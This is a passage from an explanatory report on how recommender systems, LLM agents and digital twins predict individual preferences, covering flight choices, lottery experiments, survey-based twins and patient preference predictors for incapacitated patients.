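Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The difference is 1.2, so the probability that she chooses B is about 0.77. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5.

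The software estimates her weights by searching for those that make her past choices most probable, but several sets may fit a short record. Weights of −2 per $100 and −0.47 per hour, for example, also give B a probability of about 0.77. The earlier weights imply that she would pay $30 to avoid an hour's layover, while these imply $23.50. If avoiding a 12-hour layover costs $300, or $25 an hour, the probability that she pays is 0.65 under the earlier weights and 0.41 under these. Determining which set is right requires data on her choices between flights that trade price against time at different rates.

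Doubling both original weights leaves her trade-off at $30 an hour but raises the probability that she chooses B to 0.92. The larger the weights, the more closely her choices follow the scores and the less they depend on things outside the model. For example, she may once have chosen a long layover to have lunch with a friend, and a model that contains only price and hours will treat that choice as random.

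### Borrowing from people with similar tastes

A new customer has made too few choices for the software to estimate her weights. Many products also have features that are hard to list, and it is harder to list what makes a novel enjoyable than a flight's price and layover. Collaborative filtering avoids both problems by using many people's preferences to predict one person's. According to *Enhance Large Language Models as Recommendation Systems with Collaborative Filtering* (2025), it assumes that someone who has often given the same ratings as you is more likely than a random person to agree with you about the next item.

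One common version, matrix factorization, works like this:

1. Put all the ratings in a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. Most cells are empty.
2. Give every person and every item a short list of numbers, which can be random at first.
3. To estimate how well a person and an item match, multiply the first number in one list by the first in the other, do the same for the rest, and add the results.
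4. Compare the predictions with the ratings in the table, adjust the numbers to reduce the errors, and repeat many times.
5. Use the final numbers to fill in the empty cells.

Nobody tells the software what the numbers mean. One might end up separating romances from thrillers, while another has no obvious interpretation.

Chen and colleagues write a rating as the sum of the item's common appeal, the person's usual generosity with stars, the match between the person and the item, and noise such as the mood of the evening. Suppose that a novel's common appeal is 3.6 stars and that a reader usually gives 0.2 stars more than other people. Her numbers are 1.0 and −0.5, and the novel's are 0.8 and 0.4. The match is (1.0 × 0.8) + (−0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6, so the predicted rating is 3.6 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 4.4 stars. The prediction leaves out the noise because nobody can know beforehand what mood she will be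 in when she reads the book.

The survey *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) notes that collaborative filtering works poorly when the table of ratings is too sparse. A person with two ratings has given the system too little to compare with other people's ratings. The method can also seem more personal than it is, because much of its accuracy may come from predicting what most people like. *Rushes* (2026) tested several methods on 8,293 choices among four options. Random guessing predicted about 25 per cent of the choices, and always naming the most popular option predicted 36.4 per cent. Collaborative filtering predicted 37.7 per cent, so popularity accounted for nearly all of its improvement over guessing.

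### Reading what a person has written

An LLM can use text that collaborative filtering ignores. In a simple set-up, the model takes a person's past reviews and a description of a new book, then predicts how many stars that person would give it. A reader may have written that she gave up on a novel because it kept switching narrators, a reason her two-star rating doesn't record. The model also has general knowledge from its training, perhaps including which other novels switch narrators.

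Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared collaborative filtering with predictions from free-form descriptions of people's preferences. The descriptions had a large advantage when a person's history was short and remained competitive as it grew. With such a description, a reader could get useful book recommendations from an assistant that has little record of her behaviour. But an LLM that uses the description still depends on other people, because it learned from text that many of them wrote, some of which may discuss the same books.

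Cruz and colleagues also found that an LLM could condense the text into a table of readable features that kept most of its predictive value. Combining the text, the features and the table of interactions worked best, so each contained information the others lacked. Sanner (2023) had already reported, in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, that LLMs could compete with collaborative filtering for new users with little history.

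LLMs don't always learn a person's preferences well. GPT-5 correctly predicted only 34.2 per cent of the choices in *Rushes* even with the user's history, which was worse than naming the most popular option. Current models are much stronger than GPT-5, but the type of data may matter as well. A list of past choices leaves out the reasons for them, which readers often give in reviews.

In many systems, an LLM summarizes a person's history in a short profile that she can read and correct. *SteerEval* (2026) reports that most studies of such profiles found them about as accurate as existing recommenders, and sometimes better. But these summaries can leave out important information. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) labelled 1,500 users by the genre they reviewed most and examined how a model represented their profiles. The representations formed clear groups, but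 the groups reflected the profiles' wording more than the users' tastes. A simple classifier using the representations identified the main genre of 45 per cent of users, while guessing "romance" for everyone would have been right for 53 per cent.

It is also hard to tell whether a profile is good. *Textual User Taste* (2026), which considers profiles that several services would share, notes that there is no single correct profile to compare them with. The person can say whether she recognizes herself in the description, but the choice blindness experiments showed that people may accept and explain choices they never made.

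### Past choices or written instructions

People increasingly tell AI systems directly what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent to book the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may choose one with an extremely long layover because she did not think to rule that out. It might have inferred from her past bookings that she would object.

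Ellis and Huang tested which kind of information works better by having 267 American adults choose between lotteries. Each person first made 13 choices, for instance between a certain sum and a chance of a larger one. While still able to see these choices, the person wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. People had a reason to write carefully, because an agent's decision might determine their bonus. Each person then made 13 similar new choices. Two agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices, one from the earlier choices and the other from the instructions.

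The researchers measured the match rate, the share of a person's choices that a system predicts correctly. They also tested an agent with no information about the person, an agent with instructions that Claude had written based on the person's choices, and a standard economic model of risk-taking that used the same logit formula as the flight example.

| Information about the person | Average match rate |
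|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy past choices | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from 13 past choices | 73% |
| 13 past choices | 74% |
| 13 past choices, using the economic model | 75% |

Predictions from past choices were three percentage points more accurate than predictions from instructions. The difference is statistically reliable but small, about 0.4 of a choice out of 13. The first row shows that an agent can predict 65 per cent of these choices from what people generally do. Learning about the individual added at most nine points for the AI agents. The LLM had no advantage over the economic model, which is unsurprising because a few numbers describe a lottery completely.

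Two past choices did as well as the instructions if they were informative. Choices between lotteries of similar value worked, and so did choices designed to expose the inconsistency that Allais described. Two easy choices were not enough, presumably because most people answer them the same way.

The instructions that Claude wrote did about as well as the choices themselves, so words can carry nearly all the useful information. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" more often, while Claude more often mentioned "expected value", the average payment a lottery would give if someone played it many times. But when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than people's own.

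The results also varied widely between people. Past choices predicted better for 46 per cent of them and instructions for 28 per cent, and the two methods tied for the rest. Among people who showed none of the inconsistencies that Ellis and Huang looked for, the two methods did about equally well. Each inconsistency lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for instructions and by 2.6 points for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show inconsistencies have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words but still influence what they choose.

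When people had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, only 56 per cent picked the one that predicted them better, excluding ties. That is not significantly different from chance, although a sample of this size can't rule out a modest ability to choose well. Most people picked the agent they believed was at least as good as the other, so their mistake was in what they believed about the agents.

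The experiment favoured past choices because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. If a traveller is about to resign from her job, her record of monthly flights is misleading, but she could correct it in one sentence. The match rate also counts an instruction as wrong whenever the person chooses differently, even if the instruction describes how she would prefer to choose.

### When words add something

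A system with both kinds of data must weigh one against the other. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined this with recordings of a game that 42 people at a Chinese university played with AI agents. In each round, the player and the agent could talk before deciding whether to cooperate. Both gained if they cooperated, but a player who broke a promise could gain more. Eight other LLMs then tried to predict what the players had done.

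Given only the players' earlier decisions, the LLMs ranked a random cooperative round above a random uncooperative one 80 per cent of the time. Adding the conversations brought no detectable improvement. In rounds where players had said what they would do, adding that round's conversation barely changed overall accuracy, from 73 to 74 per cent, but accuracy rose from 76 to 95 per cent when players kept their word and fell from 65 to 17 per cent when they broke it. The LLMs gave too much weight to what players said. When a player announced a move they had not yet made in that game, the LLMs put the chance that they would follow through at 69 per cent on average, but players did so only 40 per cent of the time.

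Players in that game had a reason to mislead, which the traveller doesn't have when she instructs her own assistant. The results are more relevant to a company's sales agent, which might offer a discount because a customer promises to buy. The LLMs were also fairly small, and the researchers had switched off their step-by-step reasoning, so stronger systems might weigh promises more sensibly.

Words can also help a great deal, as Chen and colleagues found when they studied 551 film guesses that members later followed with an actual rating. Adding the guess to all the data the recommenders had reduced the average squared error by 26 per cent. Summaries of a member's earlier guesses about other films could not replace the guess about the current film. The members may have seen a trailer or heard about the film from a friend, and the site had no record of either. They also had to judge only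 one film, while the people in the lottery experiment had to write a rule for choices they had not yet seen.

People can also ask for something they have rarely chosen. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a way for users to adjust their recommendations with requests such as "I want content that helps me learn about other perspectives". If someone has spent years clicking on articles she agrees with, her clicks give little evidence that she wants this.

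If people struggle to write instructions, a system can interview them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* proposes having an LLM ask the questions, so that users don't have to anticipate every awkward case. The traveller to Washington, for example, wouldn't have had to think of layovers if the system had asked about them. The system still has to turn the answers into a prediction. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, had an LLM convert people's free-form descriptions of their tastes into numerical scores for the roles they might be assigned.

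Such numbers can be too precise for the evidence behind them. Eichelbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, used LLM interviews to help predict how people would rank rental homes. When the LLM set the weights directly, the predictions were worse than with fixed starting weights that ignored the interview. A version that set the weights probabilistically, using the LLM, ranked pairs of homes 25 per cent more accurately. If the traveller tells an interviewer that she hates layovers, it is safer to infer that an hour is worth between $20 and $60 to her than to settle on $40.

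### From a probability to a booking

The model outputs a probability, but an agent has to book one flight. If the probability of 0.77 is correct and the traveller faces the same two flights many times, an agent that always books B will match her choice 77 per cent of the time. An agent that books B on a random 77 per cent of trips and A on the rest will match her choice only 65 per cent of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). A system designed to maximize its match rate will therefore never book A, although she would choose it on 23 per cent of trips.

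This may partly explain a result in *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), which compared the choices of personalized AI agents with new choices by the people they represented. The agents' choices differed more from person to person, but each agent's choices were less varied than the person's own. For the traveller, a better estimate of her weights would not raise the match rate above 77 per cent. The system would need to know what leads her to choose A on the other trips.

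## How accurately systems predict individuals

An agent that matches 77 per cent of a traveller's flight choices may have learned a lot about her preferences or nothing. If most passengers prefer the flight without a layover, a system that always picks that flight could do just as well with no data on her. To judge a score, a reader needs to know how accurate a guess that ignores the person would be, and how often the person gives the same answer when asked twice.

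### Four ways to score a prediction

The match rate suits choices between separate options, such as flights. For ratings on a scale, researchers usually give partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (average error ÷ range of the scale).

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the system predicted 6, the error is 1 and the range is 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This measure is generous, because a system that always predicts 4 can never miss by more than 3 and so never scores below 0.5.

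Accuracy also doesn't show whether a system can tell people apart. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) imagine two people with similar backgrounds who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A system that predicts 3 for both is off by one each time. So is a system that predicts 3 for the first and 5 for the second, but it correctly predicts who feels less in control. The correlation between predictions and answers across people captures this difference. For a given question, it is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the answers, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

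The fourth measure, relative accuracy, divides a system's accuracy by people's test-retest consistency, which is how often they give the same answer when asked again later. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used it to evaluate digital twins, each an LLM given detailed data about one real person so that it answers as that person would. The twins were 72 per cent accurate. People who answered the same questions again a few weeks later matched their own earlier answers with 82 per cent accuracy by the same formula, so the twins' relative accuracy was 88 per cent (72/82).

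| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 59% | 72% |
| Digital twins | 72% | 88% |
| The same people, asked again | 82% | 100% |

Random answers score 72 per cent in the last column, so the twins' high score there overstates how well they predict people. The twins closed only 56 per cent of the gap between random answers and people's own consistency.

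Relative accuracy can also exceed 100 per cent. If the traveller chooses flight B on a random 77 per cent of trips, she repeats her choice only 65 per cent of the time. A system that always predicts B would then have a relative accuracy of nearly 120 per cent, using only the fact that she usually takes that flight.

### Formulas, friends and jokes

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by simple formulas and trained professionals, such as which parolees would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 such studies. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 63, professionals in 8, and the rest were roughly ties. Most of these studies tested predictions of outcomes such as a diagnosis or success at college, so they provide little evidence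 about predicting preferences. The professionals also barely knew the people they were assessing.

Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell (2015) compared software with people who knew the subjects personally. The software predicted people's scores on a personality questionnaire from the pages they had liked on Facebook. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the scores, compared with 0.49 for the judgements of friends and relatives. It needed about 10 likes to be more accurate than a colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. But the software had learned from thousands of other users' questionnaires how people with certain likes describe themselves. The friends and relatives had no such training, and they described the person as they saw them. The study measured accuracy against people's own answers, so it could not show that software describes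 people more accurately than they describe themselves.

Michael Yeomans and colleagues (2019) tested taste more directly. They recruited pairs of friends, relatives and partners, showed each person the other's ratings of four jokes, and asked for predictions about eight more. Given two jokes, a collaborative filtering system with the same four ratings identified the one the person had rated higher about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the human predictors. Random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, so both did poorly, and knowing someone for years apparently helps little with predicting which jokes they will like.

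### Two encouraging studies of digital twins

LLMs let researchers try to predict answers to almost any question, including ones with no earlier data. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults. Each person spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their childhood, work, health, money and politics. They then took the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and living conditions, twice, two weeks apart. In the original analysis, OpenAI's GPT-4o read each transcript and predicted the person's survey answers with a relative accuracy of 85 per cent, measured against how consistently people repeated their own answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives a figure of about 70 per cent for twins given only demographic facts, about 15 points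 lower than for twins based on the interviews.

Toubia and his co-authors used questionnaires instead, asking 2,058 Americans 500 questions in early 2025 about their personality, knowledge, economic preferences and other topics. They gave twins running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini most of the answers and used them to predict the rest, which came from a shopping study and 16 classic experiments on biases in judgement. The relative accuracy of 88 per cent comes from this study.

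Even so, the twins did not reproduce many human quirks. One question described a flu that kills 10 per cent of the people who catch it and a vaccine that carries a 5 per cent risk of death. About 45 per cent of people refused the vaccine, but only 4 per cent of twins did. In Allais's problem, every twin chose the safer option, while the people were split.

### New questions for the same people

Between April and June 2025, Peng and colleagues, a team based mainly at Columbia University, invited the people from Twin-2K-500 back for a harder test. They ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. They preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. Many of the questions were new, so their results could not have been in the model's training data. Each twin ran on GPT-4.1 and was given one person's answers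 to the original 500 questions.

| Information given to the system | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the LLM's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Most of the twins' accuracy came from the LLM's general model of how people answer. Demographic facts such as age, education and party added about one point. The rest of the 500 answers added 0.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. They did help the twins rank people, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

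They also identified five ways in which the twins distort the people they represent. The first is insufficient individuation. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and a typical twin's answers were closer to those of the LLM with no personal data than to those of the person it represented. The second is stereotyping, since the full twins' answers were even closer to those of twins given only demographic facts. The third is representation bias. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

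The other two distortions push answers in a particular direction. Peng and colleagues found ideological biases, with twins expressing more trust in other people than their humans did and objecting less to algorithms that screen job applicants. They also found hyper-rationality, in that twins tended to answer factual questions correctly and avoided some common errors of judgement. In one new experiment, people tended to stay with the option the researchers had preselected, but the twins did not. The twins did show this tendency strongly in a famous older experiment, probably because the model's training data included the result.

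A twin with these faults might serve the traveller badly in ways that are hard to notice. It could book the flight that a sensible person of her age and income would choose, which would look reasonable to anyone who did not know her.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Twin-2K-500 and the Columbia studies used the same people and similar twins, yet one appears to be a success and the other a failure. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) attribute the difference to the measures. They reanalysed both data sets and two others, comparing the twins with a rule that predicts each person will give the other participants' average answer. The rule uses no information about the person, but it was more accurate than the twins in all four data sets. On Twin-2K-500, its relative accuracy was 92.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the twins in this reanalysis.

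A system can therefore achieve high relative accuracy without any information about the individual. The correlation across people avoids this problem, because a prediction that is the same for everyone can't rank people. It has to be calculated from different people's answers to the same question. A correlation across one person's answers to many questions can be high merely because some questions get higher ratings from nearly everyone.

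Low correlations might simply mean that people answer at random, which no system could predict. Ahn and his co-authors tested this with the repeated answers in Twin-2K-500. They took each person's deviations from the average answers and worked out what share of the variation persisted:

- 39 per cent was noise that changed from one occasion to the next.
- 6 per cent was a stable tendency to answer above or below average across all questions.
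- 55 per cent was stable but specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and cilantro less.

People's tastes were thus fairly stable but mostly specific to particular things. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, whereas a person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent. Giving the twins more information, changing the model and training it on human answers all left most of this part unexplained.

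The comparison with the average answer slightly understates the twins' usefulness, because a twin can respond to a question that nobody has asked before, while the average is available only after other people have answered. But a company that wants to predict what a customer will buy usually has other customers' purchases, so a twin would need to predict better than the average does.

The twins' limited information was part of the problem. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal records and up to 650 other people's answers to each new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the records contained only modest information about the new answers. Ahn and colleagues found that twins did much better on questions about government policy than on others, perhaps because the records covered people's politics.

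Other evidence also suggests that policy preferences are relatively predictable. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes LLMs that learned to predict people's choices between proposals from two Brazilian presidential candidates. They usually did better than a rule based on each person's stated political orientation. In the Columbia studies, however, the twins' correlations were lower on political questions than on others.

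### What newer models have changed

The strongest result so far comes from a late 2026 revision of the interview study. Park and colleagues rebuilt their twins with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and tested them on 150 questions from the General Social Survey. They excluded 27 others that nearly repeated questions from the interview, because including them would have raised the interview twins' score by about three points.

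| Basis for the prediction | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Personal information clearly helps on this survey. The best twins were 13.5 points more accurate than guessing the most common answer, and they closed two-thirds of the gap to people's own consistency. Their answers also matched their own human's more often than those of a twin with no personal data, which is the reverse of the Columbia team's first distortion. Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o.

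The type of question probably explains much of the contrast with the Columbia results. Many questions in the General Social Survey are about facts or broad attitudes, which people reveal when they talk about their lives. In a check on 200 participants, the interviews contained direct answers to about 10 per cent of the questions and implied answers to another 31 per cent. For example, someone who mentions 17 years on disability benefits is unlikely to have a supervisor at work. Interview length mattered less. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, the match rate fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

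The rich data did not help predict choices that involved real money. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with another player. The best-informed twins' predictions were off by an average of 29 per cent of the range. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 28 per cent, and people's own repeat choices differed from their earlier ones by 21 per cent. The twins' choices were closer than people's to those that would have earned the most money. The twins seem to have learned what people say about themselves better than how people behave when kindness costs them money.

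Zhang and Ma of Nanjing University found less progress in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which ran the Twin-2K-500 test on six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Google's Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, so the best model barely improved on GPT-4.1-mini's 71.7 per cent. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers would produce. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 human patterns of judgement, while the other models reproduced between five and seven. None of the six was among the strongest models available in late 2026.

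Zhang and Ma also varied the information they gave the twins for predicting answers to personality questionnaires. A small set of closely related answers worked nearly as well as the full record. So the traveller's assistant might learn more from five good questions about flying than from 500 about her character.

Peng and colleagues also tested other models on their data, but the newest were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025. Neither did better than GPT-4.1. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a similar result from earlier work on a benchmark called Psych-201, where telling an ordinary chat model whom to imitate did not improve its predictions of individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a November study of personality prediction, found that many models' predictions stayed close to the population average even when their errors were small.

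Personal data can also add very little to predictions of what people like. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) used data from 1,396 people who said which qualities they valued in an AI system's responses and then rated responses from 21 LLMs. Adding personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what people in general prefer.

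### Against friends, relatives and the person

Software has beaten friends and relatives at predicting personality scores and ratings of jokes. Researchers have also compared software with relatives at predicting patients' treatment preferences. The digital twin studies did not compare the twins' predictions with those of friends or relatives. *Identity from the Outside* points out that Park and colleagues compared recorded answers and did not ask people who knew the participants well to judge the twins.

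In both Twin-2K-500 and the interview study, people's earlier answers to the same questions predicted their later answers better than the twins did. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two unlabeled charts of their values, one based on a questionnaire they had filled in and the other produced by an LLM that had read their conversations. Three-quarters thought the questionnaire's chart was more accurate. Because participants were judging their own answers against the LLM's, the result shows which chart they recognized themselves in and may not show which would better predict their choices.

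Repeating an answer is also easier than forecasting one. Someone who says twice in two weeks that she likes her job has not predicted whether she will like it in three years. A direct test would have the person and the system forecast the same later choice or feeling, and compare both forecasts with what happened. None of the twin studies did this. The Dutch study of births came close, and in it people's stated intentions alone predicted births better than the best model that used only government registers. Youyou and colleagues found that their software's personality scores predicted some outcomes, such as drug use, better than people's own scores did. But a personality score is not a forecast, and people might have predicted their drug use quite well if asked.

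The evidence is weakest for the most dramatic choices in Harari's argument, such as whom to marry. Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel (2017) asked speed daters more than 100 questions about their traits and what they wanted in a partner, then used machine learning to predict attraction. The software could partly predict who would be popular and who would like most of their dates, but not which two people would especially like each other. Harari's imagined machine would have far more data, including heart rates from every date. To test whether it predicts better than the man considering marriage, researchers would need to record both forecasts before the wedding and ask him years later how the marriage had gone. They would also need couples who married against the machine's advice, to learn how those marriages turned out.

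## Predicting for patients who cannot decide

An unconscious patient cannot say what she wants or forecast how she will feel, so a system that predicts her wishes only has to do better than the relatives who would otherwise decide. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman in intensive care with failing lungs and a life-threatening infection. A machine has kept her breathing for nearly a week, and she has suffered brain damage. Her kidneys are now failing, and her children must decide whether she should have dialysis and may soon face the same decision about a feeding tube. They try to recall any conversation that would help them work out what she would want.

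Many families face such decisions. Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when a key decision is due. David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, told the medical writer Stacey Kusterbeck that, by some estimates, someone other than the patient makes more than 75 per cent of end-of-life decisions.

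### Deciding as the patient would have decided

In many countries, law or medical ethics requires relatives to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen rather than what they themselves prefer or think best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question and a moral claim. The factual question is what the patient would have decided in her present circumstances if she had been able to. The moral claim is that this is what should happen, out of respect for the autonomy she used to have. A predictive system can help only with the factual question.

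Funer and Hempeler set out the usual order of standards. If the patient recorded her wishes in an advance directive, or worked them out with her doctors beforehand, those wishes come first. If she didn't, her relatives infer what she would have wanted from her values, past choices and remarks. If nobody knows enough about her to infer this, the relatives and doctors choose what is in her best interests, judged by what a reasonable person in her position would want.

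A predictor belongs to the second stage, so a directive outranks even a very accurate prediction. One reason is that a directive is direct evidence of a preference the patient actually formed. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that it is also itself a decision, as well as evidence of what the patient would want. If a system predicts a 90 per cent chance that a woman would accept dialysis, but she refused it in her directive, then on their view doctors should follow the directive for the same reason that they would follow her decision if she were awake.

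Most people have no directive, however, and many directives are too vague to settle the decision at hand. Relatives then have to guess. According to HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden*, Wendler and the bioethicist Annette Rid reviewed 40 studies covering 2,854 people who had decided for someone else, and found that these people often suffered emotional effects that lasted months and sometimes years.

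### How often relatives are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, predicted the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

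Some later papers describe relatives as much less accurate. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, write that relatives are "no more reliable than chance", although they also say that relatives are wrong in a third to a half of cases. Moorman and Inoue (2013), in *Predicting a Partner's End-of-Life Preferences, or Substituting One's Own?*, summarize earlier research as showing that random guesses match patients' wishes as often as relatives' predictions do.

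The 2006 review contradicts this if chance means tossing a coin. A coin would be right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, and over 2,595 pairs it would almost never reach 68 per cent. But a relative could do better than a coin without knowing anything about the patient. Suppose 80 per cent of patients want a certain treatment. Relatives who say yes at random 80 per cent of the time will be right in 68 per cent of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), and relatives who always say yes will be right in 80 per cent. An average of 68 per cent therefore doesn't show how much relatives know about the individual patient. To find out, researchers would have to compare the relatives' score in each scenario with how one-sided the patients' own answers were.

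### From population data to a personal model

The same three researchers published a forerunner of today's predictors a year later, in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). Rid and Wendler developed the idea in 2014 as the Patient Preference Predictor. It would work like this:

1. Survey a large number of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experience of illness, and ask which treatments they would want in various imagined situations.
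2. Fit a statistical model that links these characteristics to the answers.
3. When a patient loses capacity, enter her characteristics and her medical situation.
4. Report the probability that she would want the treatment.

Rid and Wendler described three ways of using the result. It could just inform a discussion between doctors and relatives. It could be a weak default, which doctors follow unless a relative objects, or a strong default, which they follow unless they have a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. In the dialysis case, the children could overrule a weak default by objecting, but they would need evidence about their mother to overrule a strong one.

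Later proposals added more personal data. Camillo Lamanna and Lauren Byrne suggested an "autonomy algorithm" that would search health records and social media for signs of what a patient would accept. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a version built on an LLM in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Developers would fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, in this case the patient's own emails, blog posts, health records and social media, and perhaps her answers to questions about imagined treatments. Relatives and doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" about dialysis.

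### What the tests have measured

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two critics of the personalised proposal, built the first working predictor with their co-workers. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest. According to Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast by an AI researcher and a doctor, the team trained three models. The first used demographic facts such as age, sex and number of children. The second added medical history, and the third also included values and habits, such as how much people minded being a burden and how often they prayed.

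*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives an average accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent for this work. According to Code & Cure, the demographic model scored above 60 per cent, while the partners of about 800 participants scored around 58 per cent. Many partners answered that they didn't know. If the team counted those answers as wrong, the partners scored lower partly because they admitted not knowing instead of guessing.

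The relevant comparison is again a guess that ignores the individual. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, an analysis of 1,469 people from the same Swiss survey programme, 65.2 per cent wanted resuscitation, so always guessing yes would be right about 65 per cent of the time. If the best model's 70.6 per cent is the share of people it predicted correctly, it beat that guess by only five or six percentage points. If the score instead gives equal weight to the group who wanted resuscitation and the group who didn't, the same guess would score 50 per cent and the gain would look much larger.

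The Swiss answers that the model learned to predict may also have been poorly informed. Only 9.3 per cent of respondents knew that a 70-year-old who receives resuscitation outside hospital is very unlikely to survive to discharge. Those who knew this were 18 percentage points more likely to decline resuscitation, after adjustment for social and health differences. A model can therefore predict a person's answer correctly but be wrong about what she would have said if she had known the odds.

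Researchers have also tested LLMs on easier predictions. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* describes 50 synthetic patients modelled on real patients' choices. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted 70.5 per cent of choices correctly in one experiment. In another, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample choices to 64 per cent with ten, and further samples made little difference. But Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, explain that scores of about 70 per cent came from data in which patients had similar preferences. Such data can show that a model learns what patients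 generally want, but not whether it can distinguish one patient's preferences from another's.

The method of personalization also affects accuracy. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether LLMs could predict individuals' moral judgements about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Showing an LLM 20 of a person's earlier decisions brought little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted 82 per cent of new ones when people had to pick a patient, and 76 per cent when they could remain undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information about the person, but the LLMs failed to use it. People were choosing treatment for strangers, not for themselves, and newer models may learn better from examples.

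Earp and colleagues expect a personal model to do much better. They cite the interview study of digital twins and write that 85 per cent accuracy would be "much better than most human surrogates". But the twins' 85 per cent was relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, whereas relatives' 68 per cent is simply the share of answers they matched. By this simpler measure, even the newer interview twins scored only about 69 per cent, on questions that were mostly not about medicine.

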